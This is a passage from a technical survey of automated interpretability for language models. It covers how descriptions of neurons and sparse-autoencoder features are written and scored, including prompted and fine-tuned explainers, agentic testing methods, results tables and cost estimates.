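All the tests so far concern the text that activates a feature. But a feature also adds its decoder direction to the model's internal state, which affects later layers. The pattern that activates a feature may not resemble what the feature then causes the model to write.

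Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. It fires wherever such words are likely to come next, and those places have no simple pattern in common. A description based on the text that activates it had a detection score of only 0.6. An explainer could name what the feature promotes in one word, but to score higher on detection it would have to work out where the model is likely to produce such words.

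A full description of a feature sometimes needs both the text that activates it and the words it promotes. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, show a feature that fires on competitive business and financial text and promotes the idea of war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". They compared descriptions from activating text with descriptions from promoted words for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both input and output tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23 they covered different aspects that could be combined, for another 23 the promoted words suggested a more general concept, and for 13 there was no clear relation.

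Their input-based score is a generation test. Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the researchers record the feature's highest activation in each sentence. A description passes if the average of these values is higher for the first five sentences than for the other five.

For the output-based score, the researchers hold the feature at each of four fixed values while the subject model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", which yields 12 short texts. They do the same with two randomly chosen features. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, picks which of the three sets of texts matches the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The table gives the share of descriptions that passed for SAE features in the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with margins of error of up to three percentage points.

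| What the explainer worked from | Input-based | Output-based |
|---|---|---|
| Activation examples | 56.4% | 49.6% |
| Words that the feature's vector favours | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| Words that become likelier when the feature is amplified | 25.4% | 53.1% |
| All of these together | 62.7% | 51.6% |

Activation examples are clearly better for predicting when these features fire. No method has a clear lead in predicting how the features affect the model's output, and every method fails at this about half the time. In their main results, Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that descriptions based on promoted words did better at predicting output effects, so the advantage seems to depend on the model and the layer.

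Input-based scores for neurons and SAE features are not comparable. Descriptions from activation examples passed 85.6% of the time for neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the model. But a neuron has some activation on every sentence, so even an irrelevant description would pass about half the time. An SAE feature can stay at zero on all ten sentences, and the resulting tie counts as a failure.

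Paulo and colleagues measure effects on output with intervention scoring. They cut each of 30 prompts off at the first token where the feature fires, and let the subject model write up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A scoring model reads each passage, followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the researchers record how probable it finds the description as the next words:

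intervention score = average log p(description | amplified) − average log p(description | normal)

If "reputation" has a probability of 1% after an amplified passage and 0.1% after a normal one, the difference in log probability is ln 10, or about 2.3. The researchers compare features only at equal strength, measured by how far the amplification shifts the next-token probabilities. Otherwise they could amplify any feature until the model repeated one word, which would be easy to describe.

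Trained SAE features scored higher than random directions, and real descriptions scored higher than shuffled ones. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, which suggests that some features that look uninterpretable from their activating text have effects that are easy to name. Each feature had a separate description for each test, so this result doesn't mean that describing the input well makes a description worse at predicting the output.

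Changing a single neuron's activation has very little effect on what the model writes. Puri and colleagues use a similar measure, faithfulness, based on how much more often the described concept appears in the model's writing when they change the activation. On its scale of 0 to 1, Gemma-2-2b's neurons averaged 0.01 and its SAE features averaged 0.16.

Huang and colleagues used a stricter causal test on GPT-4's neuron descriptions. Suppose a neuron is described as representing years, and the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers run the model on "The year after 2000 is", copy the neuron's activation, and insert it into the run about 2023. If the description is correct, the answer should change to 2001. The score is the share of swaps that produce the expected answer.

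They applied this to tasks involving numbers, verb tense and capital cities, and swapped whole groups of neurons at once. Choosing the highest-scoring neurons whose descriptions matched the concept worked about as well as choosing at random, except for numbers, where it did somewhat better. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words worked far better, although it had the advantage of using the test inputs. The layers therefore contained groups of neurons that mattered to these tasks, but GPT-4's descriptions were little help in finding them. Swapping a single neuron never changed the model's behaviour, which suggests a problem with using neurons as units as well as with their descriptions.

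### One description for many features

A description can also be true of a feature without identifying it. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 SAE features that experts had labelled by hand in two small models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features, though some of the experts' notes were more specific, for example narrowing it to algebra or scientific text.

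Identifying one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits of information. The labels supplied 6.65 bits on average, leaving a shortfall of 2.85 bits, which is equivalent to choosing among roughly seven equally likely features.

The earlier tests would not reveal this directly, because each is run on one feature at a time. McCann proposes a discrimination score. For each feature, researchers would find others that fire on much the same text, then collect excerpts on which only one feature of each pair fires. A judge model should rate the feature's own excerpts as the better fit for its description. A description that suits both features equally well would score about 0.5. McCann has not yet run this test and estimates that it would take roughly 32 times as many judgements as detection.

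The 82.1% figure is probably too high for SAE features in general. Most of the most common labels concern singular and plural forms, so the experts had labelled many closely related features. McCann expects machine-written descriptions to collide even more often but has not measured this, and longer descriptions would rarely match word for word. Some collisions are also harmless. If features in different layers fire on the same text, no description of that text could distinguish them, and only their effects on the model might differ.

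The table sets out which errors each test can expose when researchers compare explainers.

| Test | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Descriptions of the wrong kind of text, or of too little of it | Broad descriptions, if the inactive excerpts are random |
| Fuzzing | Descriptions that pick out the wrong tokens | Missing context, such as the "don't" before "stop" |
| Purity | Other meanings that the description leaves out | Broad descriptions, if few excerpts fit without activating the feature |
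| Generation | Broad descriptions, if the written texts are varied | Narrow descriptions |
| Agreement with a reference | Departures from the reference | Errors in the reference itself |
| Output-based and intervention scores | Wrong claims about what a feature promotes | Wrong claims about when it fires |
| Discrimination | Descriptions that fit a similar feature equally well | Features that always fire together |

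## Prompting a general model to write descriptions

A prompted explainer isn't trained for the task, so the quality of its descriptions depends on the model's general ability and the evidence researchers give it. Researchers show a general model marked excerpts and ask what they have in common. This basic procedure has changed little since 2023, and Zhang and Wang still treat it as the standard method for SAE features in 2026. Later work has mostly varied one step at a time, so researchers can estimate how much each step matters.

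### OpenAI's 2023 run

OpenAI had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which reused OpenAI's code, describes the method. OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training data and showed GPT-4 the five that activated each neuron most. The prompt began with a few solved examples, then listed the excerpts one token per line with the activation beside each token. GPT-4 completed the prompt with a short phrase describing the neuron.

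*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) reports that the descriptions had an average score of about 0.15. OpenAI found most of the thousand or so best-described neurons not very interesting, and reported many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not understand. Some of the more interesting neurons depend on context. Pichat and colleagues mention one that fires on "had" only in hypothetical passages, and another that fires when a sequence such as 1, 2, 3, 5 breaks its pattern. An explainer that only looks for what the active tokens share will miss both.

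Bills and colleagues also paid contractors to write descriptions, which were better than GPT-4's. Average scores rose with the size of the explainer, but Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow. Scores were lower in later layers and dropped sharply as the subject model grew. OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain.

These results weaken the case for waiting for better general models. Explainers improve, but so do the models people want to understand, and in 2023 the size of the subject model had a stronger effect than improvements in the explainer. The figures are specific to neurons and to the 2023 version of GPT-4. Later studies of SAE features reached different conclusions about several of OpenAI's choices.

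### Which excerpts to show

OpenAI got better descriptions from the excerpts with the highest activations than from random ones. Pichat and colleagues report that the top five excerpts worked best, that adding more helped little, and that including excerpts with lower activations made the descriptions worse.

Paulo and colleagues found the opposite for SAE features. They compared three ways of choosing the excerpts for each feature: those with the highest activations, a random sample of all active excerpts, and equal numbers from each tenth of the activation range. Descriptions based only on the top excerpts scored lower on average, in both detection and fuzzing, than descriptions from the other two methods, which scored about the same.

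One of their features shows why. When the explainer was given only the top excerpts, it described the idea of a buffer, something that separates or protects. This description scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. When the explainer was given excerpts from the whole range of activations, its description also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. The feature seems to respond to a string of letters, although its strongest activations all involve one meaning.

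For another feature, the wider sample made the description worse. The top excerpts led to a description of food and leftovers that scored 0.89 on both tests. In excerpts from the whole range, the weaker activations obscured the pattern, which led to a vague description of tokens near prepositions, articles and possessive words. That description scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than guessing.

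The two studies probably disagree because they tested descriptions differently. Paulo and colleagues drew equal numbers of active test excerpts from each tenth of the activation range, so a description based on the top excerpts was also tested on text unlike any the explainer had seen. OpenAI tested descriptions on the strongest excerpts and a few random ones. Neurons may also respond to more unrelated things at low activations than SAE features do. A researcher who wants to know what a strong activation means can reasonably show the explainer only top excerpts, but the description may be wrong about most of the unit's activations.

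The number and length of the excerpts matter less. Paulo and colleagues found that scores rose slightly with more excerpts and then levelled off, and that changing their length made little difference. They expect their 32-token excerpts to miss features that depend on longer passages.

Some features have too few excerpts to choose from. When Paulo and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of web text, 15% of an SAE's 131,000 features never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. For the features that did fire, the choice of text had little effect on the scores.

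### How to mark the activations

OpenAI's token-by-token list takes about four times as many tokens as the text alone and breaks up the sentences. Lee and colleagues tested four alternatives. "Summary" gives the plain text followed by a list of its most active tokens. "Highlight" puts square brackets around those tokens in the text. A third format combines the two, and a fourth adds the activation values of the highlighted tokens.

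They tested each format on random neurons from all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, with GPT-3.5 (20 neurons per layer) and GPT-4 (10 per layer) as explainers and a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator. Five of the authors also rated descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which format had produced them. They rated only descriptions of neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's run.

| Format | Tokens per prompt | Simulation score, GPT-3.5 | Simulation score, GPT-4 | Human rating, GPT-3.5 | Human rating, GPT-4 |
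|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's list | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Summary | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Highlight and summary | 1,032 | 0.124 | 0.119 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| Highlight, summary and values | 1,360 | 0.109 | 0.122 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

The Summary format raised GPT-3.5's average score by 30% and its average rating by 0.8 points, with less than half as many tokens. For GPT-4, the differences between formats were not statistically significant.

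The prompt format can still change the description of an individual neuron. One example published with *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* is a neuron that fires on the letters "amy". GPT-4 described it as "adjectives related to texture" when given only highlighted text, presumably because the excerpts contained words such as "creamy". GPT-4 correctly described a partial word when the prompt also listed the active tokens. Raters gave the first description 2.6 and the second 4.6.

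Lee and colleagues found that adding activation values lowered GPT-3.5's scores, and concluded that extra information can overload an explainer. Paulo and colleagues mark the active tokens with double angle brackets and list their values after each excerpt. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, adding the values raised the median fuzzing score from 0.75 to 0.76 and the median detection score from 0.73 to 0.74. A stronger model may make better use of the values, but these gains are tiny.

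### Solved examples and step-by-step reasoning

A solved example shows the explainer how specific its answer should be. In one example from Paulo and colleagues, three excerpts have the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" marked. The answer, "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment", covers both the marked words and the tone of the surrounding text. More solved examples do not necessarily help. Choi and colleagues got better descriptions with one than with several.

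Paulo and colleagues also asked the explainer to reason before answering by listing some of the marked words, noting what the excerpts had in common, and then forming a hypothesis. The median fuzzing score stayed at 0.76 and the median detection score fell from 0.74 to 0.73, so they left this step out to save time and computation. Their explainer was Llama-3.1-70B, and the result could be different for newer models trained to reason at length.

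### Stronger explainers

Paulo and colleagues also found that larger explainers scored higher, but the gains were small among strong models. Descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than those by Llama-3.1-70B, and both scored about as well as a human's. The researchers note that they had not optimised the prompt for Claude, which might have done better with a prompt tailored to it.

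Price differs more than quality. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The later pipeline of Paulo and colleagues costs about $200 per million features, excluding scoring.

The 2023 and 2025 comparisons differ too much to show that models caught up with people in between. OpenAI's contractors described neurons, while the later comparison concerned SAE features, and the scoring methods differed. A careful person also has less room to improve on a model's description when a feature is easy to describe. A model's description can be as good as one by a person who read the same excerpts and still fall short of the best possible description, because excerpts on which a feature is active don't show where it is inactive.

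### Looking for counterexamples

*SAGE* gives an example of this problem. From the top excerpts for a feature in the small model Qwen3-4b, GPT-5 made the natural guess that the feature responds to English negative contractions with "n't". The feature responds to "can't", but "won't" and "don't" did not activate it at all when the researchers tested them.

OpenAI had already tried a remedy in 2023, which was to have GPT-4 write possible counterexamples, measure the neuron's activations on them, and let GPT-4 revise its description. This raised scores. In vision, an agent called MAIA goes further by choosing its own experiments, such as generating or editing an image to see whether a unit still responds. Atkinson and Feucht report that on artificial units with known answers, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, the older trained explainer, and slightly preferred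 them to descriptions written by people.

Counterexamples can also come from existing text. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. They also have the explainer write its description in separate components and refine it through a branching series of revisions. Both changes improved the descriptions, and the similar sentences exposed biases in existing methods that random text had not revealed.

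Such tests matter most for descriptions that people would like to be true. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined features that appeared to represent reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of these candidates fired after the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into a text. An explainer shown only excerpts of reasoning would probably have called these "reasoning" features, though many may respond to words that often accompany reasoning. The researchers also had a language model write counterexamples for the candidates.

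### Agents that test their own descriptions

*SAGE* includes testing in the process of writing a description. GPT-5 reads the ten excerpts that most strongly activate a feature and proposes four hypotheses, at least one of which must concern text that should not activate it. For each hypothesis, GPT-5 writes a test text, and the system measures how strongly the feature responds. GPT-5 then accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, revises it or designs another test. Finally, it reviews the evidence, requests more tests if needed, and combines the accepted hypotheses into one description.

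The baseline was a set of one-pass descriptions in the style of Neuronpedia. GPT-5 wrote both sets from the same excerpts, so the difference comes from the procedure, not the model. The researchers sampled ten features from each of four layers in three models. Their generation test measures how often a newly written sentence reaches half of the feature's highest recorded activation. Their prediction test is a form of simulation score. The table averages the published results over the four layers.

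| Subject model | Generation, one pass | Generation, *SAGE* | Prediction, one pass | Prediction, *SAGE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Across all three models, the generation score almost doubled, from 0.30 to 0.59, while the prediction score rose from 0.64 to 0.71. The gain in generation score probably overstates the improvement, because the agent accepts a hypothesis when a text based on it activates the feature, and the generation test measures almost the same thing. Narrow descriptions also pass generation tests easily, and many of the agent's descriptions are narrow. The agent described one feature as a detector for the exact token "terrestrial", while the one-pass version mentioned habitats, animals and planets on land.

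The prediction test may understate the improvement. Its excerpts come from groups with high, medium and low activation rather than random text, so ruling out cases such as "won't" does little to improve a description's score. Each layer's figure is also based on only ten features. The true benefit probably lies between the two results, and a test with close counterexamples would measure it better.

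The agent uses about 26,500 tokens per turn, and a feature usually needs several turns. *SAGE* gives no price in dollars, but at the rates implied by the scoring costs of Paulo and colleagues, one turn would cost roughly 1 cent with Llama-3.1-70B or 8 cents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even a single turn with Llama would cost about 45 times as much as a one-pass description, or about $9,000 instead of $200 for a million features.

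### Separate descriptions for separate meanings

A polysemantic neuron may have no accurate short description, however many tests an agent runs. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) therefore gives each neuron several descriptions. GPT-4o drafts broad descriptions from the top excerpts and splits them into single conditions. An embedding model groups similar conditions, and the system keeps one from each group. GPT-4o then revises each remaining condition in up to five rounds. In each round, it writes eight candidates, a simulator scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

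Liu and colleagues tested 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers in three models. The rewriting raised the average simulation score from 0.47 to 0.55, with gains of about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. Scores had mostly levelled off by the fifth round.

The baseline was the same system without the rewriting step, so these figures do not show whether several descriptions work better than one. They also do not show that GPT-4o learned much from the scores of earlier attempts. Five rounds of eight candidates produce 40 attempts, and picking the best of 40 independent attempts would also have raised the average, but the researchers did not run that comparison. They also define the score on the same kind of validation set used to pick the winning candidates, which could inflate the final figures.

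The system found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and about two and a half in the other two models. Some of these meanings overlap. For one Llama neuron, the first description is the token "Rolla", the name of a small city in Missouri. The second covers towns known for an institution or event, and the third covers any populated place, which includes the first two.

Meanings can also be lost between the first draft and the final descriptions. The first draft for another neuron listed words such as "calculate" and "compute" as its triggers. None of its six final descriptions mentions calculation, and three concern the "#" symbol or the start of a comment in code. The grouping step should have merged some of these and, if the draft was right, kept calculation.

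Liu and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but do not quantify it. With five meanings per neuron, the rewriting step produces up to 200 candidate descriptions, and the simulator has to score each one on many excerpts. That might be reasonable for a few neurons that matter to an investigation, but it would be hard to justify for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B.

### How much is the fault of the prompt

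When a weaker model writes poor descriptions, the prompt can be much of the cause. In the ratings that Lee and colleagues collected, GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 0.88 points with OpenAI's format but by only 0.09 with the better Summary format. The Summary format also brought GPT-3.5's simulation score level with GPT-4's on random neurons. The models may not have been as evenly matched as these results suggest, because they described different samples of neurons and ratings near the top of the scale can hide differences. Still, someone who had tested only OpenAI's format would have greatly overestimated GPT-4's advantage.

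With GPT-4 or a good open model, the prompt's wording and layout have little effect on scores. Rearranging the activations, adding their values to the prompt and asking for reasoning each changed average scores by about 0.01 or less. The choice of excerpts matters more because it changes the information available to the explainer.

The scores in OpenAI's run were low mostly because the neurons were hard to describe. The same kind of explainer and simulator scored far higher on directions that Bills and colleagues had optimised to be easy to describe, although those scores show what is possible with favourable units, not what a typical feature would get. OpenAI also found that neurons were easier to explain in subject models trained with different activation functions.

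Artificial units whose correct descriptions are known allow a cleaner test. Atkinson and Feucht describe a prompted method called SASC, in which a language model summarises the short phrases that activate a unit most. It recovered the correct description for 88% of the artificial units, and for about 67% when the researchers restricted the available text or added a lot of noise. The phrases came from the same dataset as the units, which made the task easier. Even so, when a unit responds to a simple pattern and the examples show it, general models can usually name it.

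Missing evidence accounts for a larger share of the remaining error for SAE features, which more often have a simple pattern. To distinguish "can't" from other contractions, GPT-5 needed evidence that "won't" left the feature inactive, rather than better instructions. A fine-tuned explainer that reads only activating excerpts also lacks that evidence, although training could teach it how narrow such features usually are.

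## Training a small explainer on activation examples

In October 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce made the first large attempt to train an explainer on activation examples from a language model. They used the procedure of Bills and colleagues, in which one model describes a neuron and another simulates it, but fine-tuned both models. They also generated many descriptions per neuron and kept the best. They described every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way. Transluce has released the weights of an explainer and a simulator, each with eight billion parameters, so other researchers can run both without paying for a commercial model.

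The training needed almost no human labels. A general model drafted descriptions, a simulator selected the good ones, and the explainer learned to imitate those. The explainer's quality is therefore limited by how well the simulator selects descriptions.

### Drafting many descriptions

Choi and colleagues took half of their excerpts from chats and half from web pages. Every excerpt began with the 30-token header that Llama normally receives before a user's first message, so the model processed web text as if a user had typed it. The researchers split the excerpts into three equal parts, using the first for the explainer's examples, the second to choose among descriptions, and the third as a held-out final test.

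The researchers needed 917,504 descriptions, one for each neuron's highest activations and one for its lowest. According to *Neuron Descriptions Generation*, Transluce's guide to the code, collecting the excerpts took about 64 hours on two A100 GPUs, and the files take up 427 GB.

GPT-4o-mini, without fine-tuning, wrote the first drafts. Each prompt contained one solved example, chosen at random from 19 written by OpenAI, and 10 to 20 excerpts with double curly brackets around the most active tokens. The excerpts also varied from prompt to prompt. This variation was meant to produce a varied set of drafts, which is more likely to include a good one.

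Five draft explanations of the same neuron in the last layer received very different scores. The neuron's excerpts include an English notice to shareholders, a Russian answer about datasets and an Italian sentence about black holes. A draft describing technical information or official documentation scored 0.01, and one describing mentions of stability and reliability scored 0.08. A third, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. The other two scored 0.04 and 0.28.

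One of these five drafts picked at random would score 0.25 on average. The better of two would average 0.45, the best of three 0.61 and the best of four 0.74. GPT-4o-mini was able to find the pattern but usually missed it, and either more sampling or training could fix that.

Choi and colleagues also found that bracketed prompts led to better descriptions than OpenAI's list of tokens and activations. The first comparison was unfair because they had fine-tuned their simulator on descriptions from bracketed prompts. They repeated it on 100 neurons with a simulator that had no such training, and bracketed prompts again did better. The benefit may be largest for weaker explainers, as it was in tests by Lee and colleagues.

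Adding more solved examples lowered the scores, and so did asking for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers suspect this is because both make the drafts more alike. But adding solved examples also lowered scores when GPT-4o-mini wrote only one draft, so similarity between drafts can't fully explain the effect of the examples.

### A simulator cheap enough to score every draft

A simulator had to use each draft to predict activations on 25 excerpts from the second part of the text: the 20 on which the neuron was most active and five random ones. At 25 drafts per description, describing all the neurons required about 23 million drafts and more than 570 million simulations, each on one excerpt. A prompted simulator was too slow for this because it has to be a large model to do the task without training, and its prompt is several times longer than the excerpt.

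Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solely to simulate a neuron's activations from a description of the neuron. In one training case, the description is about due dates and deadlines for submissions or applications, and the text is "Submissions are due September 1st", which Llama splits into eight tokens. At each token, the simulator predicts the neuron's activation as a whole number from 0 to 10, instead of predicting the next token as an ordinary language model would. It needs no instructions or solved examples, and it processes the whole excerpt in a single pass.

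Training the simulator required accurate descriptions paired with real activations, but the researchers had no way to tell which descriptions were accurate without the simulator. They worked around this by training twice.

The first simulator was trained on about 2,100 neurons, with each excerpt paired with a randomly chosen draft description. Many of these drafts were wrong. A model trained on such data should learn to rely on descriptions only weakly, but it can still learn that some drafts fit the activations better than others. The researchers used it to rank the drafts for 2,000 new neurons, then trained the second simulator on the highest-ranked ones. This gave the second simulator about 21,000 examples, compared with 96,000 for the first, but with better descriptions. If the first simulator ranked a certain kind of phrasing too highly, the second simulator's training data has the same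 bias.

Some neurons respond to the special tokens that mark the structure of a chat, such as the start of a message. At first, the simulator couldn't score descriptions that named these tokens, because the tokens themselves ended up in its input. Choi and colleagues added four stand-in tokens to its vocabulary and made sure its first training set included all 109 neurons whose draft descriptions mentioned a special token.

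### Training on the winners

To build a training set for the explainer, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 50 drafts each for the positive and negative activations of 2,000 random neurons, and kept the draft that scored highest with the second simulator. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write that draft when shown 10 to 20 of the neuron's excerpts. Training a model on another model's outputs, or on the best of its own, is called distillation.

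The fine-tuned model wrote 25 drafts each for the positive and negative activations of every neuron, and the best of these went into the released database. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the database's descriptions of 8,000 neurons, which gave them an explainer that runs on their own machines.

| Model | Base model | Neurons in training data | Descriptions in training data |
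|---|---|---|---|
| First simulator | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | About 2,100 | Random drafts by GPT-4o-mini |
| Second simulator | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2,000 | Best drafts according to the first simulator |
| First explainer | GPT-4o-mini | 2,000 | Best of 50 according to the second simulator |
| Second explainer | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8,000 | Best of 25 by the first explainer |

The Llama explainer scored slightly higher than the GPT-4o-mini explainer, although it learned from the latter's descriptions. It learned only from the best of every 25 drafts, which helps explain the improvement. The result doesn't show that Llama is better suited to the task, because the Llama explainer had four times as many neurons to learn from and came after a second round of selection. It also shares its base model with both the simulator and the subject model, which might raise its score without making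 its descriptions more accurate. The database still uses the GPT-4o-mini version because the researchers could get descriptions faster from OpenAI's service than from their own GPUs.

### Comparison with a human expert

For the comparison with people, four experts each described several neurons. The one who consistently scored highest, a member of the research team, then described 100 random neurons, each for one sign only. This expert could check a description's score and revise it. The researchers used the second part of the text to select the best description from each side and the third part to test it.

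| Simulator | Average score, fine-tuned explainer | Average score, human | Neurons on which the explainer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted, 70 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The second simulator was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with OpenAI's 2023 prompt and no fine-tuning. The explainer's lead is statistically significant in both rows, but the evidence is much stronger in the first (p = 4 × 10⁻⁹) than in the second (p = 0.02). In both rows, the lead is a little over a tenth of the human's score. If it came purely from phrases that helped only the fine-tuned simulator, it should have vanished in the second row. But the two simulators come from the same model family, so they could share some biases.

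The explainer made 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert made about three and spent about three and a half minutes on each neuron. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the explainer is better at explaining neurons than the expert. There is no simple way to correct for the difference in attempts, because the expert could use the score from each attempt to improve the next. With 25 attempts, or an hour per neuron, the expert might well have scored higher.

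Changing the simulator affected the scores far more than whether the explainer or a human wrote the descriptions. The same machine-written descriptions accounted for 37% of the variation in activations with one simulator and 14% with the other.

For the same reason, these scores are not directly comparable with the average of about 0.15 from OpenAI's 2023 run. When Choi and colleagues used OpenAI's prompt format with GPT-4o-mini, they also got scores well above 0.15. They point out that the subject model and the text differed from OpenAI's. The test excerpts also differed, and four-fifths of them strongly activated the neuron.

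Average scores also hide how much the descriptions vary in quality. In layers 14 to 18 and in layers 30 and 31, the scores form two clusters, with good descriptions for some neurons and poor ones for many others. Average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose. The untuned GPT-4o-mini and both fine-tuned explainers showed the same pattern, so it probably comes from the neurons or the simulator and not from how the explainer was trained.

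### How scores grow with the number of drafts

Choi and colleagues measured how the average score of the best draft rises with k, the number of drafts. For the untuned GPT-4o-mini, the results fitted a power law that levels off:

S(k) = S∞ − c / kᵃ

S(k) is the average score of the best of k drafts, S∞ is the level the curve approaches, and c and a are positive constants. If a were 0.5, for example, every fourfold increase in k would halve the remaining distance to S∞. The gain from each extra draft therefore shrinks, from a lot at the second draft to almost nothing at the fiftieth. The researchers fitted the curve to results for up to 25 drafts, and it correctly predicted the averages for 26 to 50.

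The untuned GPT-4o-mini would need about 150 drafts to match the fine-tuned version's score with 50. The published measurements for the untuned model stop at 50 drafts, so the figure of 150 seems to be an extrapolation.

The fine-tuned explainers also had higher values of S∞ than the models whose drafts they learned from. This suggests that, for practical numbers of drafts, training produces a gain that a few more drafts would not. It can't mean that the untuned model would never match them, because a model that samples its words at random will eventually write nearly any short phrase, including the best one. With enough drafts, the curves should meet.

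### More drafts, a better selector or training

This method uses a fine-tuned explainer to write several descriptions and a fine-tuned simulator to choose among them, rather than prompting a model for a single description. Only the fine-tuning of the explainer makes it specialised, since a prompted model can also write several descriptions and be paired with the same simulator.

The evidence is clearest for generating more drafts. With the same explainer, simulator and neurons, the score rose along a predictable curve as the number of drafts, k, increased. Part of the rise comes from drafts that happen to suit the excerpts used for selection. This effect is small at 25 drafts, since the chosen descriptions for 100 neurons scored an average of 0.04 lower on the third part of the text.

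Nobody has isolated the selector's contribution. That would require giving the same drafts to the fine-tuned simulator and a prompted one, letting each choose a winner, and having a third judge compare the winners. The fine-tuned simulator clearly made selection faster, and without it, choosing among 23 million drafts would have been too expensive.

By the measure above, training cuts the number of drafts needed by roughly a factor of three. But that measure relies on the fine-tuned simulator, which was also used to select the explainer's training data, so part of the gain may come from wording that suits this simulator. Choi and colleagues used the prompted simulator to check their comparisons with the human and between prompt formats. They report no such check for the comparison between the fine-tuned and untuned explainers, which matters most for judging whether training helps. Until someone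 runs that check, the threefold reduction is better read as an upper estimate.

The prompted model used for comparison was also weak. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model in 2024, and stronger general models were available. The study shows that training improved this model at this task, but not that the trained version beats the best prompted model of its time or one from 2026. The natural comparison would have been with a stronger model given the same brackets, 25 drafts and the same simulator. He et al. compare a trained explainer with descriptions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their explainer reads the feature's vector instead of excerpts.

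### What it cost

The descriptions in the database cost $15,951 to write. The explainer read about 51 billion tokens and wrote 0.6 billion. Scoring took 2,891 GPU hours and cost another $5,174. The total was $21,125 for 458,752 neurons, or about 4.6 cents per neuron.

Those 4.6 cents pay for 50 drafts, 25 for each sign, so writing and scoring one draft costs less than a tenth of a cent. The explainer read an average of 2,200 tokens and wrote 26 for each draft. At 4.6 cents per neuron, describing a million neurons would cost $46,000. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their prompted method costs about $200 per million SAE features, but that covers one description per feature and no scoring. The Transluce method costs about three and a half times as much per draft, before scoring. Most of the difference between the totals comes from writing 50 drafts per neuron.

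The fine-tuned simulator saved the most money. Based on Paulo and colleagues' estimate for a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama, scoring the same drafts with that model would have cost around $200,000 instead of $5,174. The figure is rough because the two groups used excerpts of different lengths.

The total excludes all of the training and the work of collecting excerpts, which would add only about $230 at the same hourly rate. The training set for the first explainer took 200,000 drafts, less than 1% of the number in the full database. If training does cut the number of drafts per description from 150 to 50, the savings would match those 200,000 drafts after 2,000 descriptions, ignoring the fine-tuning fee and any difference in price between the two models. Prompting is therefore cheaper for describing a few hundred neurons, but training the explainer is a minor expense when describing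 a whole model.

### Limits of the descriptions

Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator could learn links between descriptions and activations that people cannot interpret, and so give high scores to descriptions that are less useful to a human reader. They suggest collecting people's own predictions of activations and training the simulator to match them, which they had not done. As partial reassurance, they found that the explainer scored well on the neurons where the human did. This shows that the simulator gives both of them low scores on the same neurons, but it is little evidence of whether the simulator gives the right description of a given neuron a higher score than a wrong one.

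The descriptions cover only the strongest activations. Transluce built a tool that finds which neurons contributed to one of Llama's answers and displays their descriptions. The researchers noticed that neurons with a large influence on an answer often have activations below the range the examples came from, so their descriptions may not apply to that answer. They also found neurons described as biblical that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. They suggest superposition as a possible cause, but a description drawn only from top excerpts would produce the same mismatch.

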